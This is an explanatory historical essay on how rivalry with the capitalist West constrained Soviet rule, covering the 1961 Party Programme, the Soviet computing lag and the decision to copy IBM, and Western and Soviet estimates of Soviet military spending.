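# Competition with the capitalist West as an outside constraint on Soviet rule

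## How was the Soviet Union ruled, and how could a foreign rival constrain it?

The Soviet Union was a federation of republics, centred on Russia, that existed from 1922 to 1991. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) governed it almost to the end and for nearly all of that time allowed no other party. After the Second World War it became one of two superpowers, and during the Cold War it competed with the United States and its allies for more than four decades in arms, technology and living standards. Almost nothing inside the country could remove Soviet leaders or force them to change course. Richer and technically stronger rivals abroad could make their failures more damaging, but historians still disagree about how much this changed the way they ruled.

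### One party, one plan

Article 6 of the 1977 constitution described the party as "the leading and guiding force of Soviet society". A party handbook from the Novosti Press Agency (1985), a Soviet news agency, quotes this clause alongside a blunter line from Lenin, the founder of the state, who called the party the vanguard of the working class, "which rules directly". Formally, the party set the country's direction and the government ministries carried out its decisions. In practice, the general secretary and the Politburo, a committee of a dozen or so senior men, held power. The party also controlled appointments to every important post in industry, the army, the press and the courts, and the people who held those posts, the *nomenklatura*, were the Soviet elite. Ballots listed only one candidate, and censors checked newspapers before publication.

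The general secretary's authority reached so far that the Politburo had to support Nikita Khrushchev's campaigns for corn and chemical fertiliser even while they badly damaged the economy, according to a 2008 Hoover Institution essay by the economist Paul Gregory. The only limits came from inside the party apparatus. *Drafting the Third Party Programme* (Sandle 2005) recounts how party officials fought Khrushchev's proposal to make them give up their posts at regular intervals, through at least ten wordings, until little of the idea survived. In 1964 his colleagues removed him. These checks were real, but they protected officials and did nothing for ordinary citizens.

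The party ran a command economy, in which the state owned the enterprises and set output, prices and investment by plan. A planning agency and the industrial ministries told each factory what to make and which supplies it would get. Factories had no market in which to buy or sell, and prices did not reflect scarcity. Managers therefore had an incentive to promise little output and ask for a lot of supplies, and planners responded with more orders. "They give us every day decree upon decree," the minister of heavy industry complained in 1931, and Gregory found a defence contractor making much the same complaint fifty years later. Loosening the plan alone did not help. When planners set easier targets in 1976, hoping that managers would use their resources better, output growth slowed and efficiency did not change.

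The Soviet leadership had few reliable measures of how well its economy was performing. A ministry that wasted steel did not go bankrupt, and no opposition newspaper could campaign against it. Comparison with other countries' results was one of the better measures the leadership had.

### The promise of 1961

The party claimed the right to rule because it understood where history was heading, not because people had chosen it. It said it was leading the workers through socialism to communism, a classless society so productive that everyone would receive according to need. Sandle argues that, without democratic legitimation, the party had to rely on these ideas to justify its rule. The promise of shared abundance was the reason to put up with rule by a vanguard party, so failing to deliver it on time was a political problem as well as an economic embarrassment.

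On 31 October 1961, under Khrushchev, a party congress adopted the Third Party Programme, which promised that Soviet output per head would pass that of the United States by 1970. By 1980 the housing shortage would be over, the Soviet people would have the highest living standard in the world, and communism would exist "in the main". Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, in *Building communism by numbers*, trace the planners' calculations behind these pledges. Yearly meat consumption, for example, was to rise from about 32 kilograms a person in 1958 to 85 by 1975. They read the Programme as a kind of contract. Although the party did not have to win votes, it had bound itself to targets that anyone could check and that it could not revise without admitting failure.

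Some of the numbers were unreliable from the start. Fedor Burlatsky, one of the drafters, remembered the working group objecting that growth forecasts for the two economies were "taken out of thin air". The official who had brought them opened a typed volume and pointed to Khrushchev's signature beside a note to include them, which ended the discussion. Khrushchev had also warned the drafters against promises the party could not keep.

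The Programme made it unusually easy to measure the party against the West, because it named the rival and the year and counted in things people could see in their own kitchens. It also left the party with nobody else to blame, since, as Fokin and his co-authors observe, a state that owns everything cannot blame empty shelves on market failure. *Communists*, Time magazine's report on the Programme, pointed out that some of its rosiest goals, including supermarkets, had long been commonplace in capitalist countries.

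American intelligence analysts doubted that the Programme was about consumers. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961), a memorandum finished six days after Khrushchev presented the plan, summed it up as "more of the same": heavy industry would come first, and consumers would probably get an even smaller share of output in 1980 than the 60 percent they were getting in 1961. This forecast fits poorly with the idea of a welfare contract. But the forecast is about where resources would go, while the idea of a welfare contract rests on what the party had said in public, and the public promise is what matters for comparison with the West.

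By the deadline, even published Soviet statistics showed the gap in living standards. The Wilson Quarterly (1985) compared them with foreign figures and found that in 1981 about 65 percent of Soviet households had a refrigerator, against more than 90 percent in the United States and 80 percent in communist Poland. Real Soviet consumption per head had roughly tripled since 1950, but the party had told people to judge its record by comparison with the West.

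### How large was the gap?

The same CIA memorandum put Soviet industrial production at the end of 1960 at about 42 percent of the American level. If Soviet industry grew by 9 to 10 percent a year, as planned, its output in 1970 would match American output in 1960. If American industry grew by 4.5 percent a year in the meantime, the Soviet Union would fall short of its boast for 1970 even if it met the plan, with output at about two-thirds of the American level that year and equal to it around 1980.

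The CIA later estimated that Soviet gross national product (GNP, a country's total output) peaked at 57 percent of the US level in 1970. Critics consider even this too high, partly because it is difficult to value goods that were poorly made or that shoppers did not want. Because the Soviet Union had more people, even the CIA's estimate puts its output per head at a little under half the American figure in 1970, the year set for overtaking America.

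The main events of the rivalry, for orientation:

- 1945: The Soviet Union and its Western allies defeat Germany. Soviet troops remain in Eastern Europe.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1953: Joseph Stalin dies, and Khrushchev comes out on top in the struggle to succeed him.
- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
- 1961: East Germany builds the Berlin Wall in August. The CPSU adopts its Third Programme in October.
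- 1964: Leonid Brezhnev replaces Khrushchev.
- 1972: The superpowers sign their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles.
- 1979: Soviet forces invade Afghanistan.
- 1983: President Ronald Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences against ballistic missiles, partly based in space.
- 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes general secretary.
- 1987–88: Gorbachev strips the industrial ministries of much of their power and closes the party's own industrial departments.
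- 1989: Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe.
- 1991: A coup by hardliners fails in August. On 25 December the Soviet flag comes down over the Kremlin.

### How a rival abroad could matter

An external constraint is a penalty that a ruler suffers, because of a foreign rival, for governing badly or falling behind. Only a peer rival, meaning a foreign power strong enough to defeat, outcompete or credibly outshine the ruler's state, can constrain a ruler much. Peers need not be equal in size, and the United States was a peer rival to the Soviet Union even though its economy was larger.

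Competition with the West could constrain Soviet leaders through three channels. The most direct was military and technical competition. A state that falls too far behind in weapons and the industry that supports them risks defeat or having to give way in a crisis. Keeping up is also expensive. Khrushchev told the 1961 party congress that the economy would be growing even faster if the imperialist countries did not force the Soviet Union to spend on defence.

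Comparison by the elite was another channel. Senior officials and their advisers saw foreign statistics that the public did not, so the comparison could constrain Soviet rule without public involvement, provided it troubled them. In 1958 Anushavan Arzumanyan, who directed a Moscow institute for the study of the world economy, sent Brezhnev a memorandum proposing to track the Soviet Union against the United States on labour productivity, energy, milk, eggs, refrigerators and television sets. He also proposed comparing Soviet consumption with that of American workers, leaving out the extravagance of the rich, which would favour the Soviet side. Institutes like his later sheltered economists with unorthodox views, and some of the people who shaped the reforms of the 1980s began their careers in those circles.

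Citizens also made comparisons. For their opinion to constrain a ruler, they had to know something about life elsewhere, and their disappointment had to hurt him through slack work, strikes, emigration or simple disbelief rather than through elections. This took several steps, and in a police state any of them could fail.

The channels overlapped. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that much of the new thinking among Soviet officials in the 1980s largely reflected worsening material conditions. If they are right, some of what looks like the effect of elite comparison was the effect of military and economic strain on officials' thinking. They also complain that few studies had established how tight the economic constraint was or exactly which decisions it affected.

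### Pressure to do what?

A foreign rival can put two kinds of pressure on a ruler. Pressure to perform is pressure to make the country productive and militarily strong, whatever that does to the population. Pressure for restraint is pressure to treat the population better or repress it less. The same rivalry can produce both, and it is easy to mistake pressure to perform for pressure for restraint.

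The draft party programme that Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International, wrote in August 1938 is a clear example of pressure to perform. It called for ten to fifteen years of accelerated construction in heavy industry, railways, chemicals and electricity, all as preconditions for the "decisive defense of socialist achievements" against a capitalist world that, according to Stalin's theory, was bound to grow more aggressive as communism came nearer. The draft also promised consumers a good deal, including free bread. Stalin twice wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin beside the old Marxist prediction that the state would one day wither away. His mass arrests were under way at the time, and Fokin and colleagues take the comment as a judgement that a country preparing for war could not do without coercion.

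The welfare pledges of 1961 are a fair example of pressure for restraint, in the sense of better treatment. The party used American living standards as its benchmark and promised shorter working hours, better pensions and a decent flat for every family. Repression had also eased by then. Time magazine credited Khrushchev with dismantling much of Stalin's police state, though it added that he had rebuilt the party as the country's dominant force. It is much harder to tell whether the West contributed to that easing than whether it inspired the welfare pledges.

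### Four ways to respond

A ruler whose country is behind a rival can reform, mobilise more people and resources, copy or steal what the rival has, or stop people from comparing the two countries. Soviet leaders tried all of these, often at the same time.

Reform meant giving enterprises more say over their own affairs. The idea was already under discussion in 1931 and returned in the early 1960s. The prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, tried a version in 1965, but the ministries stifled it. The same idea was the core of Gorbachev's first proposals after 1985. Mobilising harder meant more investment, higher targets and tighter discipline, as in the 1938 draft and again in the disciplinary campaigns of the early 1980s. Copying was routine, and much of the civilian economy's technical progress came from imitation, imports and reverse engineering. The CIA expected the chemical targets of 1961 to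 depend heavily on equipment from Western Europe. Copying can narrow a gap, but the Programme promised to overtake the rival, and a country that waits for its rival to invent things will have trouble doing that.

According to Sandle, the authorities took the Programme out of public circulation so that people could not compare its predictions with reality. In 1981, after the deadline had passed, Brezhnev proposed revising it. The press report *Kremlin efficiency call* records that he did not directly mention the pledge to surpass the United States.

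Of these responses, only reform threatened the leadership's power. Copying and censorship left that power intact, and mobilisation if anything increased it. Gregory's Hoover Institution essay argues that Gorbachev's predecessors saw the system's weaknesses but also understood that control of the economy, however badly they exercised it, was the ultimate source of their power. From 1930 to 1985 they reshuffled ministries but left the essentials of the system unchanged.

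## How far behind was Soviet computing, and why?

In the late 1960s, after Soviet engineers had spent more than fifteen years designing their own computers, Soviet leaders made it official policy to copy Western ones. The country failed to catch up over the next two decades, and whether the copying was to blame is still disputed.

### From original designs to IBM copies

The first Soviet computer, the MESM, was running in Kiev by 1951. Its designer, Sergei Lebedev, later built larger machines in Moscow. According to *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015), the military wanted computers badly enough that in January 1950 the government set two teams to compete. The Academy of Sciences built the BESM, and a machine-building ministry built the Strela. The Strela won in 1954, and the seven copies that followed helped design the hydrogen bomb. An improved BESM became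 the fastest computer in Europe.

While this was going on in secret, Soviet newspapers were denouncing American "thinking machines". They were just as hostile to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Engineers avoided the phrase "logical operations" because it might suggest that machines could think. The campaign faded after Stalin's death, and the 1961 Party Programme called cybernetics crucial to building communism. Some people in Washington took this seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology" managed by self-teaching computers.

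The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 in the United States. Soviet factories had made only about 5,200 digital computers in the previous fifteen years. The best Soviet designs were respectable. Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, ran at about a million operations a second. But the Soviet Union built few of these machines, and a program written for one Soviet model generally would not run on another.

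In 1966 the government decided to build a single family of compatible computers, in which small and large models would run the same programs. IBM had announced such a family, the System/360, two years earlier. *Minding the Gap*, a University of Maryland history thesis (Cappiello 2010), describes a disagreement among officials over how to carry out the plan. Mikhail Sulim, who worked in the radio industry ministry, was negotiating with the West German firm Siemens and the British firm ICL. The Council of Ministers preferred the IBM design, although IBM was not a willing partner. On 30 December 1967 the Council and the party leadership issued a resolution that ordered several new computer enterprises, allowed them to buy foreign equipment and diverted effort from domestic research. Kosygin had argued at the 1966 party congress that buying foreign patent rights would save hundreds of millions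 of rubles on research.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) dates the final choice of the IBM pattern a little later, to about 1969, when five East European countries joined the project. The first machines went into production in 1972. Their official name was ES EVM, short for Unified System of Electronic Computers, but most people called them Ryad, the Russian for "row" or "series".

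The engineers copied IBM's logical design (the instructions a program could use and the way the machine organised its data) and worked out the circuits themselves. IBM's technical documents, some public and some not, helped them more than captured or purchased IBM machines did. No Ryad model matched a particular IBM model exactly, and compatibility varied. Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020, while the East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble.

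Other copies followed. The SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers were close enough copies of those made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to run DEC's software unchanged, and in 1981 ten Soviet managers and engineers received a State Prize for developing them. Soviet designers based the Agat personal computer on an Apple design. In the second half of the 1980s, Soviet plants began making copies of the IBM PC.

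### The lag in years

The most careful contemporary estimate of how many years Soviet computers lagged behind American ones is the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). It compared the dates when customers in each country first received civilian products that did the same job.

| Technology | US lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory (RAM) | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
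| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| Software for large multi-user and real-time systems | 5 to 10 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The supercomputer figure is based on the gap between 1976, when an American customer received the first commercial supercomputer, and 1985, the earliest the analysts expected a Soviet one.

Dates of first delivery understate the Soviet lag, because a country can deliver one good machine long before it can deliver thousands. For mainframes, the CIA thought that quantity, quality and value for money added about four years to the lag, which brings it to eleven or twelve. By the end of 1981, DEC alone had almost 100,000 minicomputers installed around the world, while Soviet officials were hoping to reach 1,000 a year of their main series. Western estimates of the overall computer gap in 1985 ranged from 10 to 15 years, according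 to *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989), a book from the US National Defense University.

The difference in scale is clearest in personal computers. Brooks and Wohlforth cite an output of 51,000 in the Soviet Union in 1987 and 8,668,000 in the United States, or about 170 American machines for each Soviet one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *USA/USSR* (1991), a handbook compiled jointly with the Soviet statistical office, has almost the same numbers for that year and lists Soviet output as 8,800 in 1985 and 240,600 in 1989. The American figures may include imports, so they are better evidence of how many computers Americans were buying than of how many American factories could make.

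On these figures the ratio fell from nearly 700 to one in 1985 to about 80 to one in 1988, but the Soviet Union was starting from almost nothing and missing its own targets. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the five-year plan called for 1.1 million computers by the end of 1990. Output from 1986 to 1989 came to about 443,000. Pravda, the party newspaper, estimated that the country would need 28 million personal computers to catch up with the West, according to another Tech Monitor report. Producing that many at the 1989 rate would have taken more than a century.

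In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, Janouch reports hearing several versions of a joke told by Muscovites. In it, Japanese experts who have come to assess Soviet electronics tell their hosts that they had expected a lag of 15 or 20 years but now think it is "forever".

### Why the factories fell behind

Most of the causes were ordinary features of the command economy that did unusual damage in a fast-changing industry. A computer factory has to change its designs and suppliers constantly, unlike a steel mill, which can make roughly the same product for twenty years. A factory working to an annual plan could not easily get a component that was not in the plan, and shortages were worst for the newest products.

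Responsibility was also scattered. The CIA (1987) found 30 ministries involved in developing and producing personal computers. Each ministry guarded its own plants and information, and sometimes had reason to obstruct the others. The instrument-making ministry built most Soviet minicomputers but depended on the electronics ministry for its chips. In 1983 American analysts learned that the electronics ministry planned to sell competing minicomputers of its own. Because of secrecy, institutes working on similar problems often did not know about each other and duplicated work.

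Soviet researchers had proposed a national computer network that would link every enterprise and help to plan the whole economy in real time. Instead, Gerovitch writes, each ministry got its own management system, incompatible with the rest. These systems produced a great deal of paper. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, and a factory manager still needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

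Factory managers had little reason to take risks. They had to meet production quotas, and introducing a new model meant stopping the line and retraining workers, so there was a good chance they would miss the quota. Poor quality did them much less harm than a missed quota. Design institutes were separate from factories, and engineers sometimes had to rework a finished design because the assigned plant could not build it.

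In a market, angry customers would have exposed some of these problems, but Soviet customers could not switch to another supplier. They got little help with installation and waited a long time for repairs, and their complaints rarely reached the designers. Soviet newspapers covered these problems. The bibliography of *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) lists two articles from 1973, one in Izvestiya entitled "At one-third of capacity: why computer efficiency is low" and one in Pravda about who was going to service the machines.

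Low output helped keep quality low. American chip makers told analysts that they had learned to make reliable chips largely by making huge numbers of them, because mass production quickly reveals what causes defects. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which would have left Soviet engineers with far fewer failures to learn from.

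### Copying a target that moves

Copying is a cheap way to catch up in a technology that has stopped improving, but computers were improving fast. If American performance doubled every three years, and a Soviet team needed six years to copy the best American machine and get it into production, the best American machine by then would be four times as powerful as the copy.

- In year 0 the team starts to copy the 100 machine.
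- In year 6 it delivers a machine that performs at 100. The best American machine now performs at 400, and the team starts to copy that one.
- In year 12 it delivers a machine that performs at 400. The best American machine now performs at 1,600.

Soviet performance has quadrupled in six years, but the Soviet machine is still four times slower than the American one. Just before the second delivery, customers are still buying the first copy, which is almost twelve years out of date and nearly sixteen times slower than the best American machine. The lag therefore varies between six and twelve years. Working harder on each copy does not close the lag unless copying gets faster, and the lag grows if each generation is harder to copy than the last.

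Both generations of Ryad computers arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they followed. In 1980 the CIA predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet Bloc would be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of around fifteen years.

Copying was also getting harder. DEC's VAX-11/780 of 1978 needed 23 circuit boards for its central processor, and American analysts expected Soviet engineers to copy a later VAX that needed only four. Knowing a chip's design was not enough to manufacture it. Where Western firms put a processor on one chip, Soviet plants often used several because they could not reliably make the single chip.

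### Export controls and theft

Western governments deliberately made all this harder. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, and computers were among the goods it controlled most tightly. Even when a sale went through, the seller might limit the machine's power, specify where it was installed and what it was used for, require regular reports on its use, or station its own staff on site.

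Cappiello argues that Western export controls held back Soviet computing even when they were relaxed. By 1967 IBM had sold computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet planners had good reason to think that Western technology would only get easier to obtain, so expensive research at home looked like a waste of money. The planners also hoped that their East European allies could buy what the Soviet Union could not. In her view, the 1967 decision made Soviet progress dependent on the country's adversaries.

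The Soviet Union tried to steal the technology it could not buy. In Time's *A Defector Warns*, a former officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, confirmed that acquiring American high technology was the agency's top priority. Software was an especially useful target because a novice with one copy of a program could make more immediately, whereas a team of engineers needed one to four years to work out how to reproduce a microprocessor.

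Most of the evidence suggests that export controls were not a major cause of the lag. The CIA's 1985 list of about ten causes does not include them. The Soviet Union also struggled to use technology it bought openly. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a tough and expensive kind used in missiles. The firm stopped making such memory itself that same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first eighteen months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than a twentieth of its capacity. The equipment was fine, but Soviet metal was not good enough. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Vladimir Putin, who served in the KGB, the Soviet security service, recalled that agents abroad grew frustrated because the economy could not absorb the stolen technology they sent home.

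### Machines that spread information

A personal computer with a printer could serve as a small printing press, which made it harder for the Soviet state to censor what people read. The CIA listed official concern about this among the causes of the lag. Soviet officials worried that people could use computers for "antirevolutionary activity" and that large numbers of the machines would loosen the state's control of information. They restricted access, so fewer people learned what computers could do. Wellman centres his book on this conflict and argues that computers and the rigid Soviet system were inherently at odds.

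Soviet leaders probably did fear letting people have computers, but it is hard to say how much that fear mattered. Soviet factories made 51,600 personal computers in 1987, and 22,600 of them were for schools, which suggests that the leadership was not determined to keep people away from computers, although a supervised classroom was safer than a private flat. Price and scarcity would have kept computers out of most flats anyway. A visiting American was quoted $17,000 for an Agat in 1984, about ten times the price of an Apple, and even a lower estimate from 1986 put its value at $5,000. Americans had about 20 million computers at home by 1987.

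### Did copying ruin a promising industry?

Sulim, who had wanted to work with Siemens or ICL, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello agrees. She writes that the field had some of the country's best minds, but the state dropped much of its original work in favour of reverse engineering, and the field soon lost some of its most productive people. The military objected too, on grounds of security and national pride.

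One argument for copying IBM was that it gave the Soviet Bloc a huge stock of working programs, which would have taken years to write. By the mid-1980s the Bloc was apparently using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. Other Western manufacturers had also built successful products on IBM's System/360 design. Before it copied IBM, the Soviet industry had been making a few hundred computers a year.

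The Soviet Union continued to design some of its own computers after 1967, which allows a rough comparison with those it copied. The Elbrus, a fast computer from the Academy of Sciences institute that had built the BESM, was a Soviet project, though its structure resembled that of an American Burroughs machine of 1970. It could in principle combine up to ten processors, but nearly all the machines delivered seem to have had only one, perhaps because the software to coordinate more was not ready. Its successor, which engineers had mentioned as early as 1977, was still not in production in September 1983. The Soviet Union was at least nine years behind in supercomputers, where it relied on its own designs, and four to six years behind in minicomputers, where it copied.

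This comparison is harsh on the Soviet designers, because the fastest machines need the best chips and disks, which were what Soviet industry was worst at making. That weakness is also the main reason to doubt that original designs would have closed the gap, since the same factories would have had to build them. Copying did rule out overtaking IBM, and it probably wasted some talented people. The partnership that Sulim wanted was a more promising alternative, because foreign engineers working alongside Soviet ones could have passed on the practical knowledge that manuals leave out. It is unclear whether CoCom would have allowed enough of this collaboration.

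### What the officers feared

For a long time the lag did not much trouble the armed forces. They had first call on the best machines, and their engineers preferred simple weapons that needed little computing. The engineers made up for unreliable parts by using more of them. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers where the American Minuteman carried one. Single computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the three-computer system as a whole did. The lag probably did matter for jobs that needed very fast computing, such as missile defence and real-time command of forces.

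By the early 1980s senior Soviet officers were worried about the conventional weapons the United States was developing, which would make full use of microelectronics. Soviet military writers began what one historian quoted by Brooks and Wohlforth calls "an all-out campaign of alarmism". They worried less about the weapons already in service than about how fast the technology was changing.

General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, later said that he and his colleagues had proposed putting all the Soviet Union's resources into microelectronics, as it had once done with nuclear weapons. The state would merge research facilities, build new ones and put the best scientists to work there. "We needed a big leap," he said. This kind of mobilisation had worked for missiles and hydrogen bombs, but the state had paid for those programmes in the 1950s, when the economy was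 growing at its fastest. By the early 1980s growth had slowed badly. Making cheap, reliable chips also takes a whole industry of competent suppliers, whereas a state can build a bomb with a few excellent institutes.

The leadership did not give the officers all they asked for. In September 1984 it removed Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, for pressing too hard for more military spending, according to the CIA assessment *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987). Military doctrine still continued to shift in line with his picture of future war, away from nuclear war and towards high-technology conventional weapons. The assessment argues that this shift made it easier for Gorbachev to win officers over to arms control.

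### Theft, mobilisation or reform?

The Soviet Union first responded to the lag with copying and espionage, which never stopped and did not require the ministries to do anything they did not want to do. Gorbachev's early measures were mostly mobilisation and reorganisation. A new body to standardise personal computers appeared in December 1985, and a State Committee on Computer Technology and Information Science followed in 1986 to get the ministries to work together. Gorbachev also hoped to move ideas from the defence industry into civilian factories. By 1987 it was clear that the defence industry had done well largely by taking the best of everything from the civilian economy, so there was much less to transfer than he had thought.

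The leadership turned to more radical measures only then. In 1987 it legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it allowed foreigners to own a majority of a joint venture. Russia had traditionally responded to a technological lag by holding down consumption and spending the money on technology. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the lag led to opening this time because the West had changed how it developed technology. Firms were sharing the cost and risk of research across borders. By one count, new alliances in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. A country outside these networks had to do everything itself, and could not make up for this by stealing finished products.

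This is a good explanation of why isolation from the world economy had become so expensive. It explains the timing less well, since the costs were visible for several years before the policy changed, and Gorbachev tried easier remedies first. Still, opening the economy had some unlikely supporters. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, and Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for defence, had both come up through the defence industry. Neither was keen on markets or on doing much more for consumers, but both wanted closer ties with the world economy to get Western technology.

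## How heavy was the arms race for the Soviet economy?

When the generals asked for a crash programme in microelectronics, the Soviet military already took a much larger share of the country's output than the American military did. This share is usually measured by the defence burden, which is military spending as a percentage of GNP. Most Western estimates for the Soviet Union in 1980 were around 15 percent, while the Soviet government admitted to less than 3. One disputed document points to more than 20 percent, about the same as Germany and Japan in 1939.

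### A budget that left out the weapons

Every year in the 1970s and early 1980s, the Supreme Soviet, the country's nominal parliament, voted 17 to 18 billion rubles for defence. The sum hardly changed while the economy grew, so defence officially took a shrinking share of the economy during a vast build-up of missiles and submarines. The economic historian Harrison calls the official figure "a transparent lie" in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003).

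Two former defence-industry officials, Yuri Masliukov and Yevgeny Glubokov, later explained that the Soviet state hid military spending by paying for weapons and military research under the budget heading for developing the national economy. The "defence" heading covered little except the forces' running costs. They put true spending in 1960 at 15.3 billion rubles, against a published 9.3 billion, so the deception must have started in the 1950s. The motive was apparently diplomatic. Moscow repeatedly proposed that both sides cut their military budgets, and a small published budget helped its case.

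Military spending was kept secret even within the leadership. Masliukov recalled that typing pools were forbidden to reproduce the totals, that authorised people carried them from hand to hand, and that some Politburo members never saw them. Gorbachev remembered only two or three people having access. This weakens any claim that the cost of the arms race weighed on Soviet decisions, because most of the people taking part in those decisions did not know the cost. They could see the shortages, but these had many causes.

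Moscow raised its published defence budget to 19.1 billion rubles in 1985, but it did not offer a much more realistic figure until 1989. In March of that year the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, still put military spending at 3 percent of GNP, and on 30 May Gorbachev put it at 9 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* (1989) compared these figures with estimates of 15 to 17 percent from American intelligence and 23 to 25 percent from the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American pressure group. The editorial concluded that nobody, including Gorbachev, knew the true figure.

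### Counting tanks and guessing prices

The CIA discarded the published budget and made its own estimate. In what it called the building-block method, analysts used intelligence to estimate how many missiles, ships, tanks and soldiers the Soviet forces had bought or maintained in a given year. They multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results.

Analysts did fairly well at counting anything large enough to observe, but finding prices was much harder because the Soviet Union did not publish what it paid for weapons. According to the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), analysts priced about 40 percent of total spending by working out what the Soviet equipment would cost to make in the United States and converting dollars into rubles. They took the conversion ratios from a few military goods whose ruble prices they knew and from similar civilian goods.

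A mistake in such a ratio directly changes the total. Suppose that a Soviet tank would cost $500,000 to build in America and that the ratio is 0.3 rubles to the dollar. The tank's estimated cost is then 150,000 rubles. If the true ratio is 0.6, the tank cost 300,000 rubles, and the same number of tanks took twice as much out of the economy as estimated.

In May 1976, the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defense burden from less than 8 percent of GNP to 11 to 13 percent. The former CIA analyst Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, recalls that about 90 percent of the increase in the ruble estimates came from a better understanding of prices and costs. The agency had learned that the army it already knew about was using far more of the country's resources than it had thought.

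The revision also vindicated some sceptics. For years they had asked how the two countries' burdens could be roughly equal when the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported a military effort at least as large. The CIA called this the "GNP paradox" and answered that the Politburo spent rubles, and that in rubles conscripts and weapons were cheap compared with food and clothing. Pay and other manpower costs made up 25 percent of Soviet military spending in rubles but would have made up 45 percent at American rates. The argument was sound but incomplete, and a year later the agency raised its estimate by about half.

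### What is a ruble of defence worth?

Better price data could not have settled everything. Economists define the cost of a gun as whatever the country could have had instead. *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, a theoretical paper Greenslade wrote for the CIA, gives the example of a $10 gun made with resources that could have produced 11 pounds of butter or four pipe wrenches. In a smoothly working market, the butter would also sell for about $10, as would the wrenches, because labour and materials move to wherever they are worth most. The price of the gun is then a fair measure of what people gave up.

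In the Soviet Union, labour and materials moved only when the plan or a ministry moved them. The resources used to make a gun might otherwise have produced $8 worth of wrenches, or butter worth $6 or $12, so the gun's cost depended on what the country would have made instead. When Khrushchev cut the army in 1955 and sent an equivalent number of people to farm the Virgin Lands, the new farmland on the eastern steppe, Greenslade thought the gain in output was far larger than the saving on defence. Turning a missile design bureau over to civilian work might have gained almost nothing. A single percentage of GNP averages over these differences, and Greenslade considered the ruble figure a very uncertain measure of the burden, though better than any of the alternatives.

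### From 2.8 to 17.3 percent

Harrison gathers the main estimates of Soviet defense spending for 1980 and compares each with the same official figure for Soviet GNP, 619 billion rubles. The United States spent 4.8 percent of its GDP on defense that year and about 6 percent in 1986, according to DBnomics' *Defense (as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product)*.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Percent of GNP |
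|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9 |
| Soviet budget as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9 |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1 |
| William Lee, low | 93 | 15.0 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, low | 96 | 15.5 |
| William Lee, high | 106 | 17.1 |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high | 107 | 17.3 |
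| *United States, for comparison* | | *4.8 (of GDP)* |

Apart from the published budget, estimates put Soviet military spending at either about 8 percent of national output or between 13 and 17 percent. Even the lower figure is well above the American share, and the CIA's is about three times the American share.

The restated budget of 1989 is probably too low. Defence plants received subsidies, so the defence ministry paid less for weapons than they cost to make. Steinberg, an independent scholar who interviewed officials in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, traced enough of these subsidies to suggest that weapons bought for one ruble in 1988 had cost about 2.3 rubles to make. SIPRI's agreement with the restated figure adds little support, because Foyen, in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, describes a study from the same institute whose contributors thought actual spending was probably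 five to seven times the official amount. For 1980 that would mean about 14 to 19 percent of GNP.

The CIA's loudest critics were Lee, who had worked for the agency, and the economist Steven Rosefielde. Both accused it of underestimating Soviet military spending and playing into the hands of Soviet disinformation. Lee pointed to a leaked figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, far above the CIA's estimate at the time. The CIA raised its estimate after the leak but said it would have done so anyway. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, attributes the heat of the dispute partly to Soviet secrecy and the CIA's reluctance to reveal its methods, and partly to the estimates' influence on the American military budget.

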